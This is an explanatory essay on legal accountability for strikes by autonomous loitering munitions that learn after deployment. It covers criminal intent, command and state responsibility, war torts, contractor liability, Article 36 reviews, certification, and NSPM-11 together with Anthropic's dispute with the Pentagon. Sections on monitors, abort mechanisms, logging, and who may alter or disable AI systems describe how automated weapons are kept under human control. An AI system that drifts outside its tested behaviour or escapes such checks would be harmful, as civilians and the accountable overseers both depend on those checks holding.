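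Learning causes a different problem for their proposal. They point out that regulators cannot tell from one patient's hallucinations whether a drug is as safe as it should be. Regulators also have to know how many other people took it and what happened to them. They can then license the drug as a type, because every pill is the same. A can be licensed this way, because every copy has the same weights. But each version of B may fly only once, which would leave no other flights of that version to compare it with.

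Regulators could instead use thousands of simulated campaigns to decide whether to license B's learning process, and require the army to ground B if it drifts too far. Anyone who skipped the simulations or ignored the drift would be to blame. Without such a licence, nobody can tell whether the driver's death was a rare failure of a reasonably safe weapon or the predictable result of one that had become much more dangerous.

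## Who can be held legally accountable for an unlawful strike?

Legal accountability does not always match moral blame. A court may have to acquit an officer who took an outrageous risk, and a state may owe compensation for a strike even if none of its soldiers deserves blame.

Suppose a loitering munition hits a civilian ambulance with large red crosses on its sides, killing the driver and two patients. The law gives medical vehicles special protection, and this one has done nothing to lose it. The strike could have happened in three ways:

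- An operator approved it. The recogniser in munition A, which never changes, classified a ladder on the ambulance's roof as a gun barrel and gave the vehicle a score of 0.9. The operator saw a box labelled "military vehicle" and clicked on it.
- Munition A selected the ambulance itself. The recogniser made the same mistake, but nobody had to approve the attack. A commander had sent A to hunt for military vehicles along the road.
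- Munition B selected the ambulance after an update. This ambulance had no ladder. B had learned from an army lorry the week before, which raised its score for an ordinary ambulance from 0.1 to 0.55, just above the threshold for an attack. Nobody had tested the new weights.

In each case, whoever approved or launched the attack might have to answer for it, as might that person's superiors, the state, and the weapon's makers. Holding one of them liable doesn't clear the others. Bérénice Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* stresses that state and individual responsibility operate at the same time.

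### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove both what the person did and what was in the person's mind. SIPRI's *Retaining human responsibility in development and use of AWS* (2022), a report from a peace research institute in Stockholm, sets out the mental states that criminal law distinguishes. For the ambulance, they would be:

- Direct intent: the person wants to hit the ambulance.
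- Indirect intent: the person is aiming at something else but is practically certain that the attack will hit the ambulance.
- Recklessness: the person sees a risk of hitting an ambulance and takes it without good reason. Many European legal systems have a close relative of this called dolus eventualis, in which the person foresees the harm and accepts it.
- Negligence: the person doesn't notice the risk, but a careful person would have.

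The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or against medical vehicles that properly display the red cross. Article 30, its general rule on mental state, requires "intent and knowledge". Someone who does not aim at a result must at least know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's appeal judges have read as virtual certainty. A commander who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the target is an ambulance falls far short of that standard. Even one who puts the chance at 60 percent does not meet it, though most people would be appalled by the decision to fire.

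Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the ICC confirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, and declined to hold people liable for merely foreseeing and accepting a risk. SIPRI considers this less settled for unlawful attacks, because the definitions of those crimes themselves include the word "intentionally", and lawyers disagree about whether it sets the same standard as Article 30.

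Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that a war crime be committed "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary says this includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and international tribunals have agreed. A reckless strike can therefore be a war crime under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute. The United States has ratified neither treaty, but SIPRI notes that ordinary US laws on negligent death might cover some conduct in war.

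The operator who clicked on the box believed that it contained a military vehicle. If that belief was honest, neither treaty makes the click a war crime. It would be different if the operator had seen red crosses on a video feed and fired anyway. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that if the crime of attacking civilians covered risk-taking, it would better capture someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill them. But Bo finds that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases of people working with machines, because the machine changes what they perceive and understand. An operator who has come to trust the box may never notice the risk, and so can't knowingly accept it. So even if a person has to approve the strike, that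 person will often not be guilty of a crime.

A's commander could rely on 3,000 clean tests, and SIPRI's experts accept that users may assume the people involved earlier did their jobs in good faith. Suppose instead that the testers had discovered the problem with ladders, and the manual warned against using A on roads where ambulances drive. If the commander read and ignored the warning, a prosecutor could use the manual as evidence of what the commander knew. It would probably prove recklessness, which is enough under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute. The manual is useful evidence because A still behaves as it describes.

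B's manual describes weights that no longer exist. If the commander wrongly believed that the test results still applied, the manual is evidence in the commander's favour. If the commander knew that nobody had tested the new weights, the case against the commander is stronger, but a prosecutor still has to link the commander's general awareness that B might have changed to the particular danger to ambulances. A court applying the protocol might accept that link. Under the Rome Statute, the commander could reply that nobody knew how likely B was to attack an ambulance, so nobody could have been virtually certain that it would. Commanders are therefore safer from conviction when their army finds out less about B. SIPRI reports that some states say they would never deploy weapons that learn online, because such weapons are unpredictable.

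### Failing to stop an attack

Suppose an operator is watching B's video feed, sees it turn towards the ambulance, and doesn't press the abort button. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the treaties describe unlawful attacks as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Additional Protocol I also obliges states to punish grave breaches that result from failing to act when there was a duty to do so. The Rome Statute has no such general provision because its drafters deleted one, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies.

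Soldiers have a legal duty to suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is protected. Breaching that duty is unlawful but isn't a war crime in itself, so a prosecutor would have to argue that letting the attack continue amounted to carrying it out. The operator must also have been able to stop it. If an ambulance appeared on screen two seconds before impact, there is probably no case. This question matters more as soldiers spend more time supervising weapons instead of firing them, and the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* presents Bo's later work on it.

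Sending the munition down a road is clearly the act of the commander who launched it. It is less obvious that the commander "directed an attack" against an ambulance that the munition picked out 20 minutes later. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, Gaeta examines whether what an intelligent weapon does can count as an act for legal responsibility, and if so, whose act it is.

Prosecutors might prefer to argue that launching B was indiscriminate, since nobody knew what it would attack, but neither treaty makes failing to distinguish between military and civilian targets a separate war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the ICC have treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks directed against civilians. Bo thinks this fits badly, because directing an attack against civilians involves meaning to hit them, and someone who fires without proper targeting has usually only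 risked doing so.

### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can also be criminally liable for crimes committed by subordinates under their effective control, if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a form of negligence, which is much easier to prove than intent, so some lawyers hope the doctrine will cover autonomous weapons.

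The simplest way to apply command responsibility would be to treat the munition as the subordinate. The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias defend this idea, arguing that commanders can direct an autonomous weapon, restrict it to an area and withdraw it from the battlefield. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders can do this with every weapon, and nobody considers a cannon a subordinate. To assess effective control, the ICC considers whether a commander can promote, discipline or investigate subordinates. None of this makes sense for a munition, which can't fear punishment. Nor can a commander hand it over to a prosecutor, which is one of the duties the doctrine imposes.

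Spadaro adds that there must be an underlying crime, including its mental element, and a machine has no guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias compare the machine to a soldier with an excuse, such as mental illness, who escapes conviction even though the superior may still be guilty of failing to prevent the killing. Spadaro answers that such excuses are rare among people, while no machine ever has the required state of mind. This answer seems right, because if the unlawful result were enough by itself, every serious malfunction would count as a crime for which a commander might have to answer.

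Command responsibility requires an underlying crime, so superiors at every level can also escape liability under it when the subordinate is human. Suppose a general never trained the operators to look for ladders and pushed them to approve targets in seconds. The operator who clicked on the ambulance acted in good faith and committed no war crime, so the general isn't liable through command responsibility either. The same is true of those above A's commander, and of those above B's commander if that commander trusted the old certificate.

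### Command responsibility as a model for human control

Matthew Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, uses the doctrine in a different way. Miller, an American army lawyer, proposes it as a definition of meaningful human control. Commanders have never controlled each pull of the trigger, but the law still expects them to plan operations, train their forces and prevent violations. A weapon would be under meaningful human control if its design let commanders do these things. At a minimum, they would have to be able to:

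- understand what the weapon can and can't do, and pass this on to their forces;
- limit when and where it operates;
- investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than people do. Its commander could use it only on roads far from any town, when traffic is light, and could set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander might also have to mark hospitals as places the weapon may not fire on, or have a person supervise the weapon.

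Spadaro's objection doesn't defeat this proposal, because Miller doesn't require the weapon to be a subordinate. Spadaro also thinks the doctrine is useful for identifying what superiors must do, such as training operators to recognise malfunctions and demanding reports after attacks. Munition A can meet Miller's conditions fairly easily. Munition B can meet the condition on time and area, but its commander's understanding goes out of date with every update. The proposal is therefore more demanding than it looks, even though it doesn't mention learning as a separate problem.

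Critics object that a weapon might do something no commander could have foreseen, leaving nobody liable. Miller answers that this can happen only once. If a satellite-guided bomb hits a house because of an unexpected fault, the pilot hasn't broken the law by relying on a well-tested weapon. But the army must then investigate, and a commander who keeps using the bombs without addressing the fault can't call the next accident unforeseeable. Spadaro largely agrees and suggests that a superior may have to withdraw a weapon until engineers have fixed it. A superior who doesn't is liable only if a subordinate then commits a war crime with the required state of mind.

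This works well for A. Once it has hit one ambulance with a ladder, every commander who uses A can learn that it may hit another. With B, engineers might correct the mistake about ambulances, but next week's update could make it attack school buses. If commanders could plead that B had never made a particular mistake before, they could use that defence for each new kind of mistake. A court could avoid this by asking whether the commander knew that B's updates were dangerous, instead of whether the commander knew about buses. A commander who used B after the ambulance strike would have known that the updates were dangerous.

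Learning also makes it harder to judge what counts as a reasonable precaution. According to SIPRI, some lawyers think a commander could be negligent for failing to install an update known to make a weapon more accurate. But installing an untested update could also be negligent. B's commander has no chance to weigh these risks, because the launch-site computer installs each update automatically.

### The state

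A state is responsible for every breach of its international obligations that can be attributed to it, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that this includes acts involving artificial intelligence. Attribution is easy in all three versions of the strike because soldiers are organs of the state. The actions of B's makers could also count as the state's own if they worked under its instructions, direction or control.

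Establishing a breach is harder. The general law of state responsibility does not require anyone to be at fault, but a particular rule may. Additional Protocol I says that civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and some lawyers think this forbids only deliberate attacks. Governments also differ over malfunctions, according to SIPRI. In the American view, unintended harm to civilians from an equipment failure "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful harm caused by their autonomous weapons, "including due to malfunction or other undesired or unexpected outcomes".

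The families of the people in the ambulance may not have to win that argument, because armed forces must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If the operator could have opened a video feed and seen the red crosses, the state probably broke this rule, even though no court could convict the operator. With A, the result depends more on what the army did beforehand. If it had tested A thoroughly, including with unusual vehicles, and the ladder was just bad luck, under the American view this would be a tragic accident.

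B's learning may strengthen the victims' case against the state. The state would find it harder to call B's attack a malfunction, because the update rule worked as its engineers intended. The army had also chosen to let B fly with weights that nobody had examined, when it could have tested them first or used A. Ignorance of the new weights may keep B's commander out of prison, but it does not help a state that kept its commanders ignorant.

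A responsible state must end the breach, promise not to repeat it where circumstances call for that, and make full reparation. But the claim usually belongs to another state, not to the victims' families. The families' government has to take up the case, and it needs a court or commission with jurisdiction over both states. Ethiopia and Eritrea could bring claims against each other because they agreed after their war to set up a claims commission. Without such an agreement, even a strong claim may never be heard.

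### War torts

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" to make compensation easier to get. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the person who caused the harm pays the victim, even if the act was not a crime. Crootof first applied the idea to unintended serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons. In 2022 Crootof extended it to lawful attacks, so that states would have to pay for the civilian harm they cause in war even when no one was at fault.

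Under this broader proposal, the families would have to show that the munition killed their relatives and that it belonged to the state. It would not matter whether an operator clicked on a box or B had learned the wrong lesson. The families also would not have to settle the disagreement between the United States and Switzerland about malfunctions. A state that had to pay for every ambulance B hit would also have a financial reason to test B's updates.

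No system of war torts exists, and the states that expect to use the most autonomous weapons have the least reason to create one. A rich army might also come to treat compensation as a running cost. Tort law has a similar problem with cars and factories, where insurers pay for accidents and prosecutors deal separately with people who cause them recklessly. War torts would likewise work best alongside criminal law.

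### Makers and programmers

A programmer who deliberately made a munition attack ambulances, knowing that an army would use it, could be guilty of a war crime. Ordinary mistakes are much harder to prosecute because many people write the code, label the pictures and run the tests, often years apart and for different companies. According to Spadaro, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the law of war applied to the programmer's work, that the work was connected to the conflict and caused the crime, and that the programmer had the required state of mind. An engineer who finished A's recogniser in peacetime would be difficult to convict, even if they had been careless about ladders.

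The timing is less of an obstacle with B, because people maintain its learning process during the war. An engineer who saw the score for ambulances rise to 0.55 and said nothing would be in a worse legal position than A's engineer. But B updates automatically, so no one may have looked at the score.

The families could also sue the manufacturer for compensation, but US law gives military contractors two protections against such suits. The first comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a marine who drowned when he couldn't get out of a crashed helicopter. The Supreme Court shielded contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers it knew of that the government did not.

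A's manufacturer could probably rely on this rule if it hadn't hidden the problem with ladders. The operator's click would not change that. B's manufacturer would have a harder time, because nobody had specified the weights that scored the ambulance at 0.55. It would argue that the army had approved the update rule that produced those weights. The families would answer that a specification isn't reasonably precise if it lets the product's criteria for a target change every night.

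The other protection applies whatever the weapon's design. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claims against both, relying on an exception for the military's combat activities in wartime. The same reasoning could block a claim over the ambulance, regardless of how the munition selected it.

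### Finding the version that acted

Every route to accountability depends on evidence, and the three versions of the strike leave different evidence. When an operator approved the target, investigators need to know what was on the screen, how long the operator looked at it, and what else the operator could have checked. When A selected the ambulance, investigators can take an unused A from the same crate and show it a picture of an ambulance with a ladder. Because all copies have the same weights, they can learn from the result what the destroyed one did.

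Investigators have to recover the exact weights of the munition that hit the ambulance, because another B from the same crate may have learned from different flights. The impact destroyed the munition's own copy, and the launch-site computer may have overwritten the other one after the next sortie. Investigators also need the pictures and labels used in each update, and a record of their order, because two copies of B that learn from the same lorry and the same ambulance in opposite orders can end up treating lorries differently.

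If the army has kept the weights, the picture of the ambulance and the records, investigators can run the system on that picture with the weights from before and after last week's update. If the score changes from 0.1 to 0.55, the update caused the change, and the records show which lorry the system learned from and which crew flew that mission. The investigators can do this without understanding what each weight means.

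It may still not explain enough for a court. Bo (2025) writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that tests of causation depend on what the developer and user could foresee, and that some AI methods may make such tests impossible. Thousands of updates might have changed a real network, none of them enough by itself. Matthew Miller thinks that if investigators can't find out why a weapon did something unexpected, its commanders will probably have to restrict its use severely or give it up.

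The accused state also usually holds the evidence. If the weapon keeps learning after deployment, the state could delete the weights used in the strike to save storage space, or refuse to release them because they would help the enemy build better decoys. Outsiders might at least be able to test a captured copy of a weapon that doesn't learn after deployment.

### A gap in the law or a failure to enforce it?

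Bo found in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with autonomous weapons or AI-supported targeting. Prosecutions over ordinary air strikes and artillery attacks are rare too, so this doesn't show that the law has a gap.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen the existing accountability gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, and neither does one who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. If autonomous weapons made fewer such mistakes than soldiers do, there would be fewer unpunished deaths, even if no court could convict anyone for the deaths the weapons caused.

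Bo objects that nobody has good figures on human mistakes for such a comparison, and that most errors now come from people and machines working together. More fundamentally, Bo does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable, because it partly reflects choices by governments, which often lack the will to investigate unintended harm and may use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how they select targets. When a strike has many stages, the analyst can blame the commander's demands and the commander can blame the intelligence, so everyone can feel innocent.

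If the operator saw the red crosses and fired anyway, a determined prosecutor with complete records could get a conviction, so the absence of a trial would be a failure of enforcement. If B's commander took an unjustified risk without being virtually certain of the result, the same prosecutor would probably lose at the ICC because of a gap in the law. That gap also protects a gunner who recklessly shells a crossroads near a hospital, but B adds to the problem by making the risk harder for its commander to know and harder for anyone to prove.

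States can narrow the legal gap without a new treaty. Their own criminal law can cover recklessness, and some states already punish certain war crimes committed through negligence. In aviation, which Bo uses as a comparison, investigators continued to blame pilots as automation took over more of the flying. A negligence law that covered only the operator who clicked on the box would repeat that mistake, because the people who set the pace of approvals or left B's updates unchecked would not be liable.

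Redefining a crime does not make a government release evidence it withholds, such as the Pentagon's unpublished findings on the school in Minab.

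## What must designers, testers and legal reviewers do?

Designers, testers and legal reviewers can help prevent an unlawful strike, whereas courts can act only after one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires part of this work, the legal review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

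### How a legal review works

Defence ministries usually assign the legal review of a weapon to military lawyers, who work with engineers and sometimes doctors. The lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects to those targets. They judge the weapon by its normal expected use and not by every possible abuse, so a rifle passes even though someone could murder a prisoner with it.

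The words "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36 allow reviewers to approve a weapon with restrictions. They might allow munition A, whose recogniser never changes, to attack tanks in open country, but forbid its use on roads where ambulances drive. Article 36 doesn't specify who must do the review or oblige a state to publish the result. A state that buys a weapon abroad must also review it, even if the seller has already done so.

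The Article 36 review suits weapons whose properties stay the same. Lawyers who approve a bullet rely on tests of a sample, and a bullet made ten years later will wound people in the same way. The four activities that Article 36 names all take place before or as a weapon enters service, on the assumption that the weapon is finished by then.

Reviewers of an autonomous weapon must also judge whether its software can do what used to be up to the soldier, such as telling a tank from an ambulance. Munition B learns after every sortie. Its reviewers can write an accurate opinion about the version that left the factory, but no lawyer has reviewed the version the army flies after the first sortie.

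### When does an update make a new weapon?

If lawyers reviewed every update, they would spend time on minor ones, such as corrections to the battery gauge. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews covers existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function, and weapons modified after passing a review. A reviewer who checks only whether the function has changed can miss dangerous changes. For example, B's function is still to attack military vehicles after it has learned to score ambulances above the threshold.

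The U.S. Department of Defense requires legal reviews of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding. The word "intended" fits B poorly, because people intended B to learn but not to start attacking ambulances.

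The rule that a substantially modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review applies to changes in the weapon's algorithms, its missions, its targets, where the army plans to use it and the countermeasures expected from the enemy. Moving A from an empty desert to a city could therefore require a new review even if its recogniser stayed the same. This is sensible, since such a move may endanger more civilians than a software update would.

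"Substantially" has no numerical definition, and whether a change looks substantial depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. Suppose each of B's nightly updates changes the recogniser's answer on 1 percent of the test scenes. Each update looks minor compared with the previous night's version, but after 30 updates as many as 30 percent of the answers may have changed. Reviewers need to compare each version with the one they last approved, as the American rule requires.

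Allies may also reach different conclusions about the same weapon because they apply different standards of human control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care". If an American company sells a munition to several allies and later updates it for all of them, each government has to decide for itself whether the update requires a new review. The CCW expert group's rolling text also covers legal reviews, but it is only a draft.

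Legal reviewers could write the conditions for a new review into their approval. They might call for one if the weapon starts to attack a new kind of object, if its error rate on a fixed test passes a set limit, or if the army wants to use it somewhere new. Testers could then tell when a condition had been met, provided that testing continued after the approval.

### The American rules on re-testing

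The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, still the latest public one, applies its re-testing rules to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. After a weapon's initial operational tests, which are trials under realistic conditions, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features have not become worse. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

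They must also look for new operating states. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an operating state as a variable that reflects the system's status. For a drone, this might be searching, tracking or attacking. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again.

The directive does not mention machine learning by name, but the Congressional Research Service's primer on American policy gives it as an example of something that could change a weapon's operating state and so require new tests. That reading is reasonable because the words "any further changes" make no exception for changes that a machine makes to itself. But the emphasis on operating states suits older software better. B searches, tracks and attacks in the same order as before, with only its weights changed, so a tester who looked only for new states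 would find nothing wrong with it.

The re-testing rule also doesn't explicitly require testers to finish before the changed weapon flies again. A careful officer would assume they must, since the directive elsewhere requires "sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected, but an officer under pressure could argue that testing B's updates at the end of the month is enough.

The same directive requires tests of a weapon with AI to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms "on new input data". Before the weapon is fielded, senior officials must check that they can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Rapid reprogramming is valuable when a weapon has started to mistake buses for army lorries, but it also makes it tempting to load a correction before anyone has found out what else the correction changed.

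Even when a weapon's software stays the same, officials must verify before fielding it that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. If the enemy started moving troops in ambulances or aid agencies took over abandoned army lorries, this monitoring would be the army's best chance of noticing that A's old test results no longer applied.

### What each design measure secures

Designers can freeze the software before a mission so that someone has a chance to test the version that flies. B's software is already frozen before its missions, but B still attacks ambulances because nobody tests its weights between flights. Freezing the software also preserves any faults it has.

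Requiring a person to approve each new version closes part of this gap. As with targeting software, a computer could show an officer every test scene on which the old and new versions disagree. The officer could review 40 such scenes in less than an hour and would notice an ambulance that had become a target. The munition could accept only weights with the officer's digital signature, which would make approval hard to skip and record who gave it. However, the comparison can reveal only changes that show up in the test scenes, so if none of them includes an ambulance, the officer will not see that ambulances have become targets. An officer who has to approve 20 versions before dawn may also start to rubber-stamp them, as officers reportedly did with Lavender's recommendations.

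Limits on area and time can hold however badly the recogniser learns, provided that they run on a separate part of the weapon that learning can't alter. A time limit is more dependable because a timer needs no outside signal. An area limit works only if the munition's position reading is correct, and an enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals could lead it over a town while the reading still shows a tank park. Designers could make it turn back whenever its position is in doubt, but then the enemy could stop an attack by jamming the signals. A limit on target type also needs a part that learning can't alter to enforce it, such as a radar receiver.

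A separate monitor can abort an attack when conditions differ from those in the tests, such as in snow or thick smoke. Suppose B flies 1,000 sorties, 20 of them in untested conditions. A monitor that catches 95 percent of those 20 and wrongly aborts 5 percent of the rest will stop 19 sorties in untested conditions and 49 in tested ones. Commanders who saw that most aborts were unnecessary would want to make the monitor less sensitive.

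Such a monitor also wouldn't save the ambulance, because B met it in the same conditions as in the tests, in ordinary daylight on an ordinary road, and only the recogniser had changed. Designers could instead install a frozen copy of the original recogniser and abort whenever the two disagree. B scores the ambulance at 0.55 and the frozen copy scores it at 0.1, so the attack stops. But an army lorry gets the same two scores, so the monitor would also cancel the improvement that the army wanted from learning. A fixed detector for red crosses would be more selective, but it would miss a cross covered in mud and wouldn't protect an unmarked aid lorry.

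Logs preserve the weights, pictures and labels that investigators need after an attack, though they don't stop the attack itself. A network with 3 million weights takes up about 12 megabytes, so a year of nightly versions from one launch site would fit on a cheap memory stick. Lack of storage would therefore be a poor reason for an army to delete old versions.

The computer can make tampering visible by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. An army that holds the whole log could still recalculate every code, so it should send the latest code each day to somebody outside the unit, such as a military inspector. The state can keep the log itself secret.

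### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would put most of the effort into this kind of work before the attack. Her paper *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) calls meaningful human control ill-defined and possibly "a red herring", and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

One of the two disasters Cummings compares happened in April 1994, when American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a surveillance plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same plane didn't know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors. People were in control at every moment, but they were short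 of time and information.

In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb hit the coordinates it was given, but the CIA had supplied the wrong ones, and a flawed review missed the mistake. The planners were best placed to prevent the deaths, and they had much more time than the pilot.

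Cummings concludes that people exercise their most meaningful control by deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions. Certification would have two layers:

- In the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions under which it stays so.
- In the design layer, the makers and the military prove by rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances.

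Cummings thinks a Tomahawk cruise missile aimed at a well-mapped building passes the second test. Weapons that use machine learning to find moving targets did not pass it in 2019, because image recognisers failed on objects in unusual positions, such as a school bus lying on its side. Cummings therefore wanted people to keep identifying such targets for the time being. But if a weapon ever proved better than people at this, Cummings thinks armies would be obliged to use it. Cummings would also end American weapon makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, so that those who certify a weapon have something to lose.

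This argument is strong where the operator has almost no time, as in the Patriot shootings. It is weaker on the strategic layer, where Cummings writes that "the line of accountability is quite clear". Tomahawk missiles hit the school in Minab. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they missed their aim, so the failure was in the human decision about the target. Nine months later, the Pentagon still hadn't published who made that decision. Certification moves the crucial judgment to people with more time, but they still need current information and a duty to explain themselves afterwards.

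Conditions may also change after someone has certified a target. A convoy, unlike a bridge, may move and stop beside a clinic. Cummings accepts that a weapon would have to adapt to such changes to respect the rules of engagement. For moving targets, then, certification can replace a person's final check only if the weapon reliably detects what that person would have noticed.

### Command and directives given in advance

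Devitt has proposed a related idea called "meaningful human command". In a 2023 chapter, Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients write down which treatments they would want if they later became unable to decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before an operation that is too fast for anyone to follow or too slow for anyone to stay attentive. The commander would deliberate over the weapon's actions and authorise them in advance.

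For a loitering munition, the directive might permit attacks on armoured vehicles within a marked valley until noon, and order the munition to crash in an empty field if it detects a red cross or loses its position. Writing this down forces the commander to think about what could go wrong. It also gives a court better evidence of what the commander knew and wanted than a bare launch order would.

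The medical comparison has limits. A commander, unlike a patient, decides about other people's bodies. When something happens that the patient didn't foresee, doctors and relatives can work out what the patient would have wanted, but a munition can only apply the conditions it has. Even those conditions are unstable in B, because what it classifies as an armoured vehicle may change overnight. The directive should therefore name the software version it was written for and lapse when that version changes.

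### Can a certificate survive continual updates?

Cummings's standard would be demanding even for a weapon that never changes. Suppose trained crews mistake one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one. Testers would need about 300 independent scenes without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon does better. If the weapon updates every night, they would need 300 new scenes each time, or about 9,000 a month. That may be possible with recorded video, but not with trials involving real vehicles, smoke and people playing the enemy.

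An authority could instead license the learning process, much as American regulators do with medical devices that use AI. The maker of such a device can submit a plan for future changes and how it will test them, and changes that follow the plan don't need new approval. A plan for B could specify where its training data may come from, how much it may differ from the last certified version and which tests each update must pass. If an update failed a test, the launch-site computer would go back to the certified version.

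A plan for a weapon would need much harder tests than one for a hospital scanner, which doesn't usually face an enemy trying to mislead it. The plan would also have to include a check before each new version flies. Otherwise, the certificate would be a prediction that B will keep learning the right things, which is in doubt. Automated tests with strict limits might be enough for small changes, with a person examining larger ones. Certification can handle frequent updates under these conditions, but B would not qualify as it stands, because it loads whatever it learned the night before.

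### Who may change the software?

A certificate is also worthless if someone can secretly replace the software it describes. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, requires American agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable, degrade or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet, describes this as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying such a system "without prior approval".

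This protects testers and commanders from a supplier that loads new weights overnight, but much less from a weapon that changes itself. If the army owns B's launch-site computer and has approved the nightly updates, no company has modified anything without the government's approval. The memorandum separately calls for rigorous testing, but it doesn't require a modification to pass a test before it is approved, and its definitions don't explain "materially".

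The rule also removes a possible safeguard, because if B's maker discovered that B had begun to attack ambulances, it couldn't ground the munitions itself and would have to persuade the army to do so. The rule is probably right, since a company that can stop an army's weapons is itself a danger, and a hacker might gain access to the switch. But it fits awkwardly with Cummings's proposal to make manufacturers liable. A company can fairly be held liable for the learning process it sold, but less fairly for updates it could neither inspect nor stop.

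The military's freedom to change software also depends on which rights it has bought. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, but has had a conflicted strategy for acquiring the intellectual property rights. Without rights to the training data and code, an army may be unable to correct a system itself, although it can still refuse a supplier's update.

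NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, many people see this clause as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

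American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that it had three days to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would either blacklist it or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

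Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated it a "supply chain risk", using a power that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems.

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier must not have a "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data.

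Anthropic's argument is mostly about reliability. The company did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had based its limits on how its models behave and fail, and that it wasn't questioning the military's expertise in running operations. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

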